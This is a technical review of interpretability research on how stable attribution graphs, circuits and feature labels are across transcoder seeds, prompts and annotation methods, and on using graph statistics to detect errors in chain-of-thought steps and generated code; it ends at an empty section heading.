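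The method therefore compares activation patterns and allows one feature to have several partial counterparts, giving more weight to features with larger activations. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, one feature responded to words such as "mom" and "dad". The method assigned 98.75% of the first feature's weight to a similar feature from another seed. That match made up only about 55% of the second feature's weight, so the second feature also did something else, a difference that a one-to-one pairing would have missed.

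### Why matched features can have different edges

Even a perfect list of matches would not make two graphs the same. An edge depends on the source feature's decoder vector and the target feature's encoder vector, and each may differ between dictionaries. If both vectors have a similarity of 0.7 to their counterparts, only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the original connection strength is certain to carry over. The rest depends on the components that the matched vectors don't share, which could add to the connection or reduce it.

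A second problem is that small changes can affect which features are active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied this in pairs of sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of neighbouring layers, mainly in Pythia-70M. The autoencoders use TopK, so a feature's activation depends on how its pre-activation ranks against all the others. The margin is how far one feature's pre-activation would have to move, with the others held fixed, to turn that feature on or off. With p for its pre-activation and p(k) for the k-th largest pre-activation at that token, the margin is

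- p − max(p(k+1), 0) for an active feature
- p − max(p(k), 0) for an inactive feature

In an invented example where only the two features with the highest pre-activations are active, features A, B, C and D have pre-activations of 5, 4, 3.8 and 1, and margins of 1.2, 0.2, −0.2 and −3. If an intervention in the previous layer lowers B's pre-activation by 0.3 to 3.7, C replaces B as an active feature. B's activation then drops from 4 to 0, and C's rises from 0 to 3.8. A standard attribution graph keeps the set of active features fixed, so its predicted activations are 3.7 for B and 0 for C.

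Li zeroed one active feature at a time in five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, which changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. When it did, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations.

Li predicted these switches by adding the graph's predicted change to every pre-activation and then selecting the k largest again. On one Pythia-70M pair, this reduced the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. On a pair of plain ReLU autoencoders, the standard graph's error was already 0.075, because a ReLU feature's activation grows gradually from zero when it switches on.

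Li did not measure JumpReLU dictionaries, the kind used in Anthropic's transcoders. A JumpReLU feature jumps from zero to its threshold, so small changes can still have large effects. But each feature has its own threshold, so one switching on doesn't force another in the same layer to switch off.

### Better predictions of features, worse predictions of output

Predicting the activations more accurately did not help predict the model's behavior. Li tested this on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to prefer, for example, "are" over "is" after a plural subject. For 4,893 interventions, Li inserted each method's predicted activations into Pythia-70M and compared the resulting change in the model's preference with the change caused by the intervention itself.

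| Prediction | Average error in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Standard graph, same features stay active | 0.146 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |
| Active features selected again | 0.285 |

The more accurate activations gave a worse prediction than assuming that nothing would happen, because Li's test held the reconstruction error at its old value. When B switches off and C switches on, the dictionary removes one large vector and adds another, even though the model's state may have moved only a little. In the five public TopK pairs, the vectors of features that switched on or off added up to a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's actual change. Normally the reconstruction error changes too and cancels the excess.

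A feature can therefore appear or disappear without an equally large change in the model's computation. A list of the features present in one graph and absent from the other counts every such switch as a difference, however much the computation changed. Li's output test covers only one task and one pair of autoencoders, so it can't show how often such a list would mislead someone studying a larger model.

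### Transferring a graph from one seed to another

Li also measured how much of one seed's graph another seed can reproduce. For this, Li trained autoencoders at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M with six different seeds. Each had 16,384 features, of which 32 were active per token. The graph between the two layers is

*W* = *E* *J* *D*,

where *D* contains the decoder vectors at layer 3, *E* contains the encoder vectors at layer 4, and *J* is the Jacobian of the part of the model between them. All the seeds share the same *J* because the model is the same.

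One way to translate the graph is to pair each feature with at most one counterpart. The other is to write each feature's vector as a combination of a few vectors from the other dictionary, which Li calls a sparse map. If *D*(A) = *D*(B) *M* and *E*(A) = *N* *E*(B) held exactly, where *M* and *N* are the sparse maps, the graph from seed A would follow directly from the graph from seed B:

*W*(A) = *N* *W*(B) *M*.

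Li scored each translation by the proportion of the original graph's squared edge strengths that it reproduced. A score of 1 is perfect, and an empty graph would score 0. For the whole graph, including features inactive at the token in question, sparse maps scored 0.57 and one-to-one matching scored 0.22. Only 20% of the decoder vectors could be fitted with a single vector from the other seed. This supports Gerasimov and colleagues' view that retraining often recombines the same directions.

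Attribution graphs normally show only active features, so Li ran a second comparison on the part of graph A that connects features active in seed A. The translation scored 0.85 when it could use every feature of seed B, but 0.47 when it could use only the features active in seed B at that token. More than half of the original graph was therefore missing or wrong in the form researchers usually compare.

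Most of the loss involved features that had narrowly missed being active. Li recovered 73% of the loss by restoring the 10% of seed B's inactive features that were closest to the cutoff. Restoring a random 10% recovered only 11%. The two seeds often contain similar information but differ in which of several closely ranked features are active. Someone comparing TopK graphs could therefore keep the features just below the cutoff, although this would make the graphs larger.

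Li also trained two runs with the same starting weights but a different order of training data. Restricting the second graph to its active features lowered the score by 0.34 in these runs, almost as much as the 0.38 between seeds. A researcher who wants to measure how much a graph depends on training should vary both the data order and the starting weights.

### The missing test on full attribution graphs

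None of these studies traced the same prompts with two complete sets of transcoders that differed only in random seed and then compared the pruned graphs. Li's graphs connect autoencoder features in two neighbouring layers at a single token and don't extend to the model's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders but compared features, not the graphs made from them.

Full graphs could be more stable than the feature counts suggest, because pruning keeps the most influential nodes and an analyst may group different features under the same label. They could also be less stable, because every feature on a path through many layers needs a usable counterpart in the retrained dictionaries. A direct test would have to compare the graphs and their predictions for the same interventions in the original model.

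Such a test is practical for small models. Draye and colleagues needed 17 hours for Llama-3.2 1B, so five seeds would take about 85 hours. Comparing the five resulting sets of graphs would show how much graphs differ when only the transcoder has changed. If researchers train a new transcoder for a fine-tuned model, its graphs have to differ from the base model's by more than that amount before they can attribute the difference to fine-tuning.

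## The same behaviour traced from different prompts

Two prompts of the same kind can give different graphs even when the model and the dictionary stay fixed. Some of these differences are correct, such as Haiku's Texas features for Dallas and California features for Oakland. But a researcher who wants to explain how a model does a task in general, or to compare two models on it, needs to know which parts of a graph would recur with other examples.

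Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this in five open models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. Most of their study doesn't use learned features. The units of their circuits are either components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) or individual MLP neurons. They chose six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
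- picking the right name in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects
- answering school science questions from an easy set and from a hard set, which count as two tasks

For each task, they extracted circuits from 1,000 prompts and measured accuracy on 200 others.

### Measuring how much recurs

Every prompt has a corrupted twin with a different answer, such as another addition problem. The aim is to estimate how much the log-probability of the right answer would change if one unit took its activation from the twin. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimates this for all units at once:

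score(u) = (*a*(u, twin) − *a*(u, original)) · *g*(u)

Here *a* is the activation of unit u, and *g* is the derivative of the log-probability with respect to that activation, averaged over five points between the two inputs. Averaging helps because the derivative at a single point can be close to zero even for an important unit. Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the same kind of difference by a modified derivative that treats attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants, much as circuit tracing does.

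The circuit for one prompt consists of the K% of units with the highest scores. The task circuit contains every unit that appears in at least P% of these single-prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a single-prompt circuit that belongs to the task circuit. For example, suppose three prompts give the circuits {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, C, E} and {A, B, F, G}. At a threshold of 60%, the task circuit is {A, B, C}, and reuse is the average of 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4, or 67%. At a threshold of 100%, only A and B remain, and reuse falls to 50%.

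Li and Subramani also tested whether accuracy depends on the task circuit. They set the circuit's activations to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing an equally large random set of other units. They define necessity as the difference between the two losses, divided by the model's original accuracy. To test whether a circuit is specific to its task, they calculated the specificity gap, which is the loss from removing that task's circuit minus the average loss from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

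| Units | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

These values are for K = 10% and P = 50%. Components recur from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's components does nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. Few neurons recur, but removing those few roughly halves the model's accuracy, mostly on the task they came from. Removing the name task's shared neurons, however, doesn't affect accuracy.

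The reuse threshold and the circuit size K both change the results considerably. For components under EAP-IG, mean reuse is 60.8% at a threshold of 85% and 38.5% when a component must appear in every circuit. Enlarging the circuits to K = 30% raises median reuse at the 50% threshold to 98.0%. For neurons, reuse is below 2% at a threshold of 75% and practically zero at 85%. Larger neuron circuits are also less specific, with gaps of 18.1 points (EAP-IG) and 14.8 points (RelP) at K = 30%.

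The high reuse of components in the Gemma models partly results from the size and composition of the circuits. Gemma-2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. A 10% circuit contains 24 components, and EAP-IG chose MLP blocks for almost all of them. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 share at least 22, so the circuits could differ little between prompts or tasks. No random set can match the composition of such a circuit, because too few MLP blocks remain outside it, so the necessity scores may partly reflect the effect of removing MLP blocks in general. In the Llama and Qwen models, which have more attention heads, the circuits for two tasks shared 45–49% of their combined components, compared with 83–88% in the Gemma models.

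Changing the scoring method altered the circuits more than changing the task did. The average Jaccard index for components (the number in both circuits divided by the number in at least one) was 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, but 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Anyone comparing circuits from the two methods would probably mistake a difference in method for a difference in behaviour.

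### How many prompts a shared circuit needs

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard had already shown that a new sample of prompts can change the circuit. With a consensus threshold, this risk depends on the sample size. Suppose a unit belongs to the circuit on 45% of all possible prompts for a task and the threshold is 50%, so the unit should be excluded. It would still reach the threshold in about 41% of random samples of 20 prompts, but in only about 0.1% of samples of 1,000.

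Li and Subramani's samples are therefore large enough to determine whether most units belong on the list of shared units. Manual circuit tracing usually covers far fewer prompts, so two researchers with separate samples could report different shared features even if they agreed on everything else. A larger sample makes the list of shared units more precise but doesn't make the graphs for individual prompts more similar.

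### What carries over to transcoder features

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma-2 2B with features from published sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the residual stream after each layer. The features behaved much like neurons. At K = 10% and P = 50%, average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with 91–100% for components on every task. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. On the logic and science tasks, feature reuse was only 2–5%. The features were about as specific to their tasks as the neurons, and a task circuit needed only about a tenth as many features as neurons (226 on average, against 2,242).

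In the name task, removing the 256 shared features that passed the 50% threshold left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, a reduction in probability by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A researcher who overlays many graphs and keeps only the shared features could therefore discard the features that select the name.

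Transcoder features probably resemble autoencoder features in this respect, since both come from sparse dictionaries and both can be very specific. In one small transcoder example, Haiku's twelve "during" prompts had no "say during" feature in common. But the reuse figures may not carry over to attribution graphs. EAP-IG gives a score of zero to any feature with the same activation on the original and the twin. An attribution graph has no twin, so it can include features for wording that all the prompts share, which would raise reuse. On the other hand, an attribution graph treats a feature at two tokens as two nodes, while Li and Subramani add up its scores over the whole prompt. Matching nodes by position would lower reuse, especially for prompts of different lengths.

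Low feature reuse also isn't always a fault, because a set of questions about fifty state capitals needs features for fifty states. The step from a city to its state recurs across these questions. Comparing individual features would miss this, but comparing groups of features labelled "the state" could find it.

### Why an average can be stable when its edges are not

Combining features can hide changes in the underlying circuit. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits of autoencoder features to steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by adding vectors to its residual stream. The method connects two features in successive selected layers if both are active on the same prompt and their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.10. It then keeps up to 30 edges that occur more often on prompts with an unwanted behaviour, such as toxic text, than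 on contrasting prompts. An edge records that two features occur together and point in compatible directions. The method doesn't calculate one feature's effect on the other, so the results apply to attribution graphs only by analogy.

Saadatinia and colleagues drew two independent samples of prompts for Gemma-2 2B and built a circuit from each. They did this for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe.

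| Similarity between the two samples | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Edges (Jaccard index) | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Features (Jaccard index) | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Steering vectors (cosine similarity) | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Assuming each circuit had the full 30 edges, the two circuits shared 26 edges for toxicity and 22 for sycophancy. The steering vectors were much more alike than the circuits, and they were more similar for sycophancy than for toxicity, even though the sycophancy circuits shared fewer edges.

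The steering vector for a layer is the average of the decoder vectors of all features with at least one edge in the circuit. Replacing an edge changes nothing if both its features keep another edge. Even replacing a feature may change little if the new one points in a similar direction. Suppose each of two circuits has n features at a layer, with m features in common, and any two different features have a cosine similarity of r. For decoder vectors of length 1, the similarity of the two averages is

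(m + (n² − m) r) / (n + n(n − 1) r).

If two circuits have eight features each and share six, their averages have a similarity of 0.75 when r is 0 and 0.94 when r is 0.3. When r is 0.3, the similarity is 0.77 even if the circuits share no features. A stable average can therefore come from features that all point in roughly the same direction, even if neither sample contains the right edges.

Saadatinia and colleagues found less stable results in other comparisons. When they compared random resamples with their original split of the data, the edge overlap was 0.43 for toxicity and 0.22 for sycophancy, and the vector similarities were 0.83 and 0.77. When they replaced only the contrasting prompts for sycophancy with others from the same source, the edge overlap was 0.20 and the vector similarity was 0.45. Steering then reduced sycophancy by only 0.014, instead of 0.070.

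Successful steering is weak evidence for the edges. In one toxicity test on Gemma, the full method reduced the average toxicity score by 0.075, and a version with a random projection in place of the trained autoencoder reduced it by 0.062. But on sycophancy, the random version failed to produce acceptable text, so the learned features do matter for some behaviours.

In circuit tracing, the counterpart of the average is a supernode, which groups related features. The combined influence of all the features in a Texas supernode probably varies less between prompts than any single edge does, but it depends on which features the researcher chooses to include.

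### Grouping and labelling the same graph

Three automated methods make this decision using different information. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) runs every feature on four or five extra prompts written by a language model, then uses fixed rules to assign each feature a role. The rules label a feature as a detector for a content word if it consistently peaks on that word. They label it as a "say" feature if it is in a later layer and peaks on words such as "is" or "the" just before a particular word.

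Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a language model, GPT-5 mini, for both steps. It describes each feature from five text examples and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, then groups the descriptions. Annotating a graph costs about 5 to 60 cents, depending on its size.

*ADAG* calculates how much each prompt token contributes to a feature and how much the feature contributes to each candidate output, then clusters features that are similar in both respects. This can reveal influences that are hard to see in text examples. In the Llama model studied, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers, so a labeller who looks only at the words around a highlighted token may miss the cause.

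Each method has settings that can change how the same graph is interpreted. Birardi and Paulo tuned their thresholds by hand on pilot graphs and didn't measure how sensitive the groups are to them. When Patel and colleagues showed GPT-5 mini the 50 most influential features of each graph, it sorted an average of 27 into 7.1 groups. When they showed it all the features, it sorted 208 into only 8.3 groups. In *ADAG*, a researcher chooses the number of clusters. The silhouette score, which is 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64. With clusters this poorly separated, a small change in the data could move many features to another cluster.

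People and programs can also differ greatly in how much of a graph they label. For the Dallas prompt, a human annotator on Neuronpedia placed 21 features in five groups, while Birardi and Paulo's program placed 458 in eight. Neuronpedia has a version of the replacement score that depends on how features are grouped, and on it the human annotation gets 0.30 and the automatic one 0.53. Someone comparing two models on this score would have to use the same labelling procedure for both.

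### Good labels without measured agreement

Patel and colleagues compared their automatic feature groups with groups made by people on 15 published graphs of Gemma-2 2B. A language model described each group, and a judge, also a language model, used the description in two tests. In the first, the judge had to find the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded in 66.6% of cases for human groups, 80.8% for the automatic groups closest to them in size, and 22.1% for random groups. In the second, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated a feature in the group. It scored 81.8% for human groups and 81.7% for automatic ones.

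*ADAG* compares human and automatic descriptions of the same groups. It scores a description by asking a language model to predict from it how strongly each token affects a group, then correlating the predictions with the real values. For eight groups in the state-capitals task, human and automatic descriptions of the inputs did about equally well (0.78 and 0.77), and automatic descriptions of the effects on the output did better (0.81 against 0.65). Human descriptions could still do better for an individual group. For the inputs to the "say Austin" group, the human description scored 0.67 and the automatic one 0.44. The program generates several descriptions for each group and keeps the one with the best score, so the results don't show how much descriptions vary between attempts.

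None of these scores measures whether separate annotations of the same graph agree. Two annotators could group the features differently, and both sets of groups could be easy to recognise from their descriptions. To measure agreement directly, researchers could give the same graph to several people, or to the same program several times, and count how often two features grouped together in one annotation are also grouped together in another. Without that measurement, when a group appears in one graph but not in a second, nobody can tell whether it is missing from the model or only from the annotation.

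### Testing the labels by intervention

Birardi and Paulo ran the kind of intervention that the earlier post on probe prompting had only planned. To test the labels for two entities, they suppressed the features labelled for one, amplified those labelled for the other, and checked whether the model then gave the second entity's answer. They did this in the original model and let its attention change. They compared the result with the effects of intervening on random features, matched for number and layer, and on the most influential features regardless of label, matched for total influence.

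| Domain | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels clearly carry information that influence alone does not. But the percentages count a pair as a success if any of several attempts worked. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the labelled groups (for capitals, the city, the state and the capital, alone or together) and searched for a suitable strength when the default failed. They also ran the search on the controls, so it doesn't explain the gap between the columns, but a single attempt with preset values would succeed less often.

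A test that only checked whether the original answer was suppressed would have been misleading. In three of the four domains, random features suppressed that answer more than the labelled features did, although they rarely produced the intended new one. If an analyst suppresses a "Texas" group and "Austin" disappears, this is therefore little evidence for the label unless suppressing a matched random group has less effect.

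Patel and colleagues tested whether their program finds the intermediate step in questions about capitals, using 50 US states and 50 countries. It produced a group for the state or country in 97 of 100 graphs. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. Setting the group's features to zero generally lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. These interventions are important because GPT-5 mini, which groups the features, is given the prompt and the model's top predictions, and could presumably supply the fact that Dallas is in Texas from general knowledge. Its instructions tell it to name groups only from the feature descriptions, but a well-known chain of facts is still an easy test. On arithmetic, where the steps are less obvious from general knowledge, the labels were too coarse to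 show the known structure.

Passing an intervention test doesn't show that a grouping of features is the only correct one. Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about 49 other states, once using their automatic groups for the Dallas graph and once using the human ones. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38, although one annotation contained more than twenty times as many features as the other.

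## Graph statistics used to detect reasoning errors

A program can compare attribution graphs by measuring only their size and shape, without labelling any features. Two teams have used such measurements to detect mistakes in a model's reasoning or code. Their classifiers beat the usual alternatives, but many of the measurements also change with the length of the text, the model's confidence or the choice of transcoder.

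In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a new set of per-layer transcoders, each with 131,072 features and at most 128 active per token. They traced a graph at the last token of every step, turned each graph into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier to predict from those numbers whether the step was correct.

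### The statistics, the data and the baselines

Zhao and colleagues computed the graphs with the library by Hanna and colleagues. They limited each graph to 4,096 feature nodes and then pruned it, for example to 80% of the influence. The numbers they took from a graph belong to three families:

- global statistics: the number of active features before pruning, the numbers of feature and error nodes left afterwards, the probability of the most likely next token, and the entropy of the output (a measure of the model's uncertainty)
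- node statistics: the average influence of the nodes, the influence of the error nodes, the mean, maximum and spread of the feature activations, and the number of features in each layer
- topological statistics: the number and weights of the edges, density (the share of possible edges that exist), degree (how many edges a node has), betweenness (how many shortest paths run through a node), the number of disconnected pieces, and the shortest path from any input token to any output logit

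The steps came from three kinds of problem. Two were computer-generated expressions with 3 to 10 operators, either Boolean, such as "(True and False) or True", or arithmetic with single-digit numbers. The third was GSM8K, a public set of school word problems. Zhao and colleagues used a larger Llama model to judge whether each step was correct. For the generated expressions, they also checked the result with a program and kept only the steps on which the model and the program agreed. They discarded everything after the first wrong step in a solution, because a later step can apply correct arithmetic to a wrong number.

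The classifier was compared with ten baselines. Five use the output probabilities, three use how the model's internal state changes from layer to layer, and two are probes, which are small classifiers trained on the average internal state. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50.

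| Problems | Steps | Wrong steps | Graph classifier | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2 | 62.6 |

The graph classifier scored highest on all three datasets, but some of the baselines were weak. Most baselines are single formulas that don't learn from labelled steps, whereas the graph classifier learns how to combine dozens of numbers. The probes do learn from labels, but they scored only 53 to 56. On two of the datasets, the linear probe did best when it used the token embeddings, which no layer had processed yet.

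Even on arithmetic, the classifier would raise many false alarms in use. When set to catch 95% of the wrong steps, it also flags 37% of the correct ones. If 120 of 10,000 steps were wrong, it would catch 114 of them and also flag about 3,660 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a research tool and consider it to require too much computation for routine checking.

### Transfer between tasks and the value of each family

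A classifier trained on one kind of problem mostly did badly on another:

| Tested on | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 61.6 | 45.8 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic | 69.6 | 92.5 | 55.1 | 90.5 |
| GSM8K | 44.4 | 57.0 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the graph. But the classifier could produce the same results by learning typical text lengths and formats, which also differ between the datasets.

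In arithmetic, removing the topological statistics lowered the AUROC from 92.5 to 90.9, compared with 89.6 without the global statistics and 88.3 without the node statistics. The shape of the graph therefore added the least. The global statistics include the probability of the top token and the entropy, which come from the model's output and don't require tracing a graph. On their own, these two scored only 61.9 and 60.0, so confidence alone can't explain the result. Zhao and colleagues did not test confidence combined with the other simple properties of a step.

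The token at which the graph was traced also mattered. A graph traced at the last token of a step explains the next token, which may be just a line break or the number of the following step. Tracing from the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being judged, still gave an AUROC of 86.0 on arithmetic. The model may already be heading for a mistake at that point, but the length of the text and the difficulty of the problem are nearly the same at both points and could also explain the result.

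### The same method applied to computer code

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same statistics to find wrong lines in short programs written by the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B. It traced one graph per line with the published Gemma Scope transcoders, allowing up to 8,192 feature nodes per graph. It skipped prompts of more than 550 characters, so the results apply only to short inputs.

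| Language | Lines | Wrong lines | Trained on the same language | Best result from another language | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,447 | 18.4% | 79.9 | 55.4 | 51.4 |
| Java | 3,126 | 38.3% | 68.1 | 62.2 | 57.5 |
| C++ | 3,423 | 33.2% | 72.2 | 59.3 | 59.1 |

He and colleagues call the transfer between languages robust, but they compare it only with the probability of the top token. When the comparison uses the best baseline for each language, the advantage in C++ almost disappears, and the classifier trained on Python does worse on C++ than the baseline.

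The labels make these results harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled the lines and was told to mark a line wrong if it, or any line before it, broke the task's requirements. Later lines are therefore labeled wrong more often, and a classifier that used only the line number could do better than chance. For Python, the AUROC rose from about 80 to nearly 92 as the programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. He and colleagues attribute the rise to richer internal activity in longer programs, but a classifier that relied on line position would probably also improve with program length.

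### Interventions on single features

Both teams also tried to correct mistakes by changing a feature. When asked to evaluate (7\*((5+9)+7)), Llama computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 instead of adding it. The classifier flagged the second step, and Zhao and colleagues followed the unusually high activations to a multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set it to zero, the model computed 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. In another problem, amplifying a multiplication feature changed the answer from −42 to the correct −41.

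He et al. report a similar repair of a binary search, a program that finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. The model had written "high = mid", which can make the program run forever. After they suppressed a feature they interpreted as "greedy matching", the model wrote "high = mid - 1".

These cases show that particular features can affect what the model writes next. They are weaker evidence for the graph statistics, because the researchers chose the features partly by their meaning and did not change a graph's density or path lengths. Neither team reports how often the same changes would spoil correct steps, or how often random features would have worked as well.

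### What each statistic measures

The most direct problem is that the number of active features before pruning depends almost entirely on the number of tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so the transcoders of Zhao and colleagues have up to 32 × 128 = 4,096 active features per token. This gives about 410,000 after 100 tokens and about 820,000 after 200, regardless of the text. If Zhao and colleagues had counted after applying their limit of 4,096, nearly every graph would have had the same value. Yet they present this count as one of five statistics that clearly separate correct from wrong steps in GSM8K. He and colleagues also highlight it, with a difference of about half a standard deviation between correct and wrong lines.

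Length is also related to errors. Llama solved 94.8% of arithmetic expressions with three operators but only 52.8% of those with ten. Zhao and colleagues tested the classifier separately on expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators, and its advantage remained, so expression length doesn't fully explain that advantage. But later steps within an expression have more text before them, and neither study lists a baseline that uses only the number of tokens or the position of the step.

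Other statistics have similar problems. The table shows which way each would usually move if the underlying computation stayed the same. These directions come from the definitions rather than measurements, and real graphs can deviate from them.

| Statistic | Longer prompt | Higher L0 | Wider dictionary | Keeping more nodes when pruning | Less confident output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node and edge counts | rise | rise | either way | rise | rise |
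| Density | falls | falls | either way | either way | either way |
| Edges per node | rise | rise | rise if features split | rise | rise |
| Shortest path from token to logit | same or shorter | same or shorter | either way | same or shorter | same or shorter |
| Concentration of influence | falls | falls | falls if features split | falls | falls |
| Error share | rises if a limit cuts off features | falls | falls | falls if pruned nodes count as errors | either way |

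Density falls in larger graphs because the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. A graph of 50 nodes with five incoming edges each has a density of 250 / (50 × 49) = 0.10, while a graph of 100 nodes with five incoming edges each has a density of 0.05. Average degree centrality, in its usual form, divides each node's degree by the number of other nodes before averaging. It is therefore exactly twice the density, so a classifier that uses both gets the same information twice.

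The shortest-path length can depend on one weak edge. If a direct edge from an input token to an output logit survives pruning, the length is 1, even if nearly all the influence takes longer routes. He and colleagues record −1 if there is no path, so a simple linear classifier treats a missing connection like a very short one. Their betweenness statistic uses edge weights, which standard programs treat as distances. Unless the program first inverts the weights, the strongest connection counts as the longest, and they do not mention inverting them.

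If pruning always keeps 80% of the total influence, the average influence per node is that 80% divided by the number of nodes kept, so it is partly another measure of the node count. The activation statistics also depend on scale, because longer decoder vectors can make up for smaller activations. Zhao and colleagues fixed the length of the decoder vectors, which prevents scale differences within their study, but two published transcoders may use different scales.

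The error share depends on how well the transcoder fits the text, so a prompt that is unusual for the transcoder can raise it even when the model's reasoning is sound. He and colleagues take a high ratio of error influence to feature influence as a sign of fragile reasoning. Their ratio sums the weights of outgoing edges, so it also counts strong edges to features that hardly affect the output. Each layer has one error node per token, so the number of error nodes before pruning grows with prompt length.

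The model's confidence affects the graph because the library adds target tokens only until they cover 95% of the probability. If the model gives one token 97%, the graph has one logit. If the top four tokens have 50%, 20%, 15% and 10%, it has four, and the features that promote any of them compete for a place in the pruned graph. Always choosing a single token would fix the number of logits, but different target tokens can still depend on different features, even in the same forward pass.

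Each study used the same transcoders and pruning thresholds for correct and wrong steps, so these can't explain why the two groups differ. The difference could still come from length, position, the traced token or confidence rather than the model's reasoning. Researchers could check this by training the classifier on those four properties alone, then measuring how much the graph statistics improve detection. When two models with separate transcoders are compared, the transcoders may also differ in L0 and dictionary width.

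### One feature split into two

The dictionary alone can change a graph. In an invented example, an input token activates a feature F in one dictionary, and F adds 2.0 to a logit. In another dictionary for the same model, two features read the same direction as F and each adds 1.0, so the total effect is still 2.0.

| | One feature | Two features |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect on the logit | 2.0 | 2.0 |
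| Intermediate nodes | 1 | 2 |
| Edges | 2 | 4 |
| Density | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Edges per node | 1.33 | 2 |
| Shortest path | 2 | 2 |
| Largest influence of a feature | 1 | 0.5 |
| Edges to the logit of at least 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The density is the same only by coincidence, and would be 0.15 if F split into ten features. A sparsity penalty discourages exact copies like these. Real splits are more likely to involve features that overlap in meaning, such as the narrow "during" features in Haiku.

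The last row of the table shows the danger of an absolute cutoff. A rule that removes every edge below 1.5 would keep F's effect in the first graph and delete all of it in the second. Some programs use absolute cutoffs. For example, *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which adapts circuit tracing to image-generating models, drops sources below a fixed strength while building a graph.

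Pruning by cumulative influence handles the split better. Suppose a third feature, G, adds 0.5 to the logit, for a total of 2.5. F then has 80% of the features' influence and G has 20%, so a threshold of 80% keeps F and drops G. After the split, each copy of F has 40%, and the same threshold keeps both copies and drops G. Both pruned graphs show the effect of 2.0, but the one with the split has twice as many intermediate nodes and edges. A threshold of 40% would keep only one copy, so the graph would show half the effect.

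Adding up the effects of similar nodes before counting them would remove this difference, if the researcher knew which nodes belong together. Mazur and colleagues merge nodes that represent the same feature at different positions in an image. This reduced the number of nodes about tenfold, from roughly 10,000 for a typical image feature, and left the sum of the attributions unchanged. Pruning then reduced the nodes by a further factor of about 2.4 and the edges by a factor of about ten. However, the merged graph can hide effects that cancel each other at different positions.

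### Dense and weight-sparse models on Lean proofs

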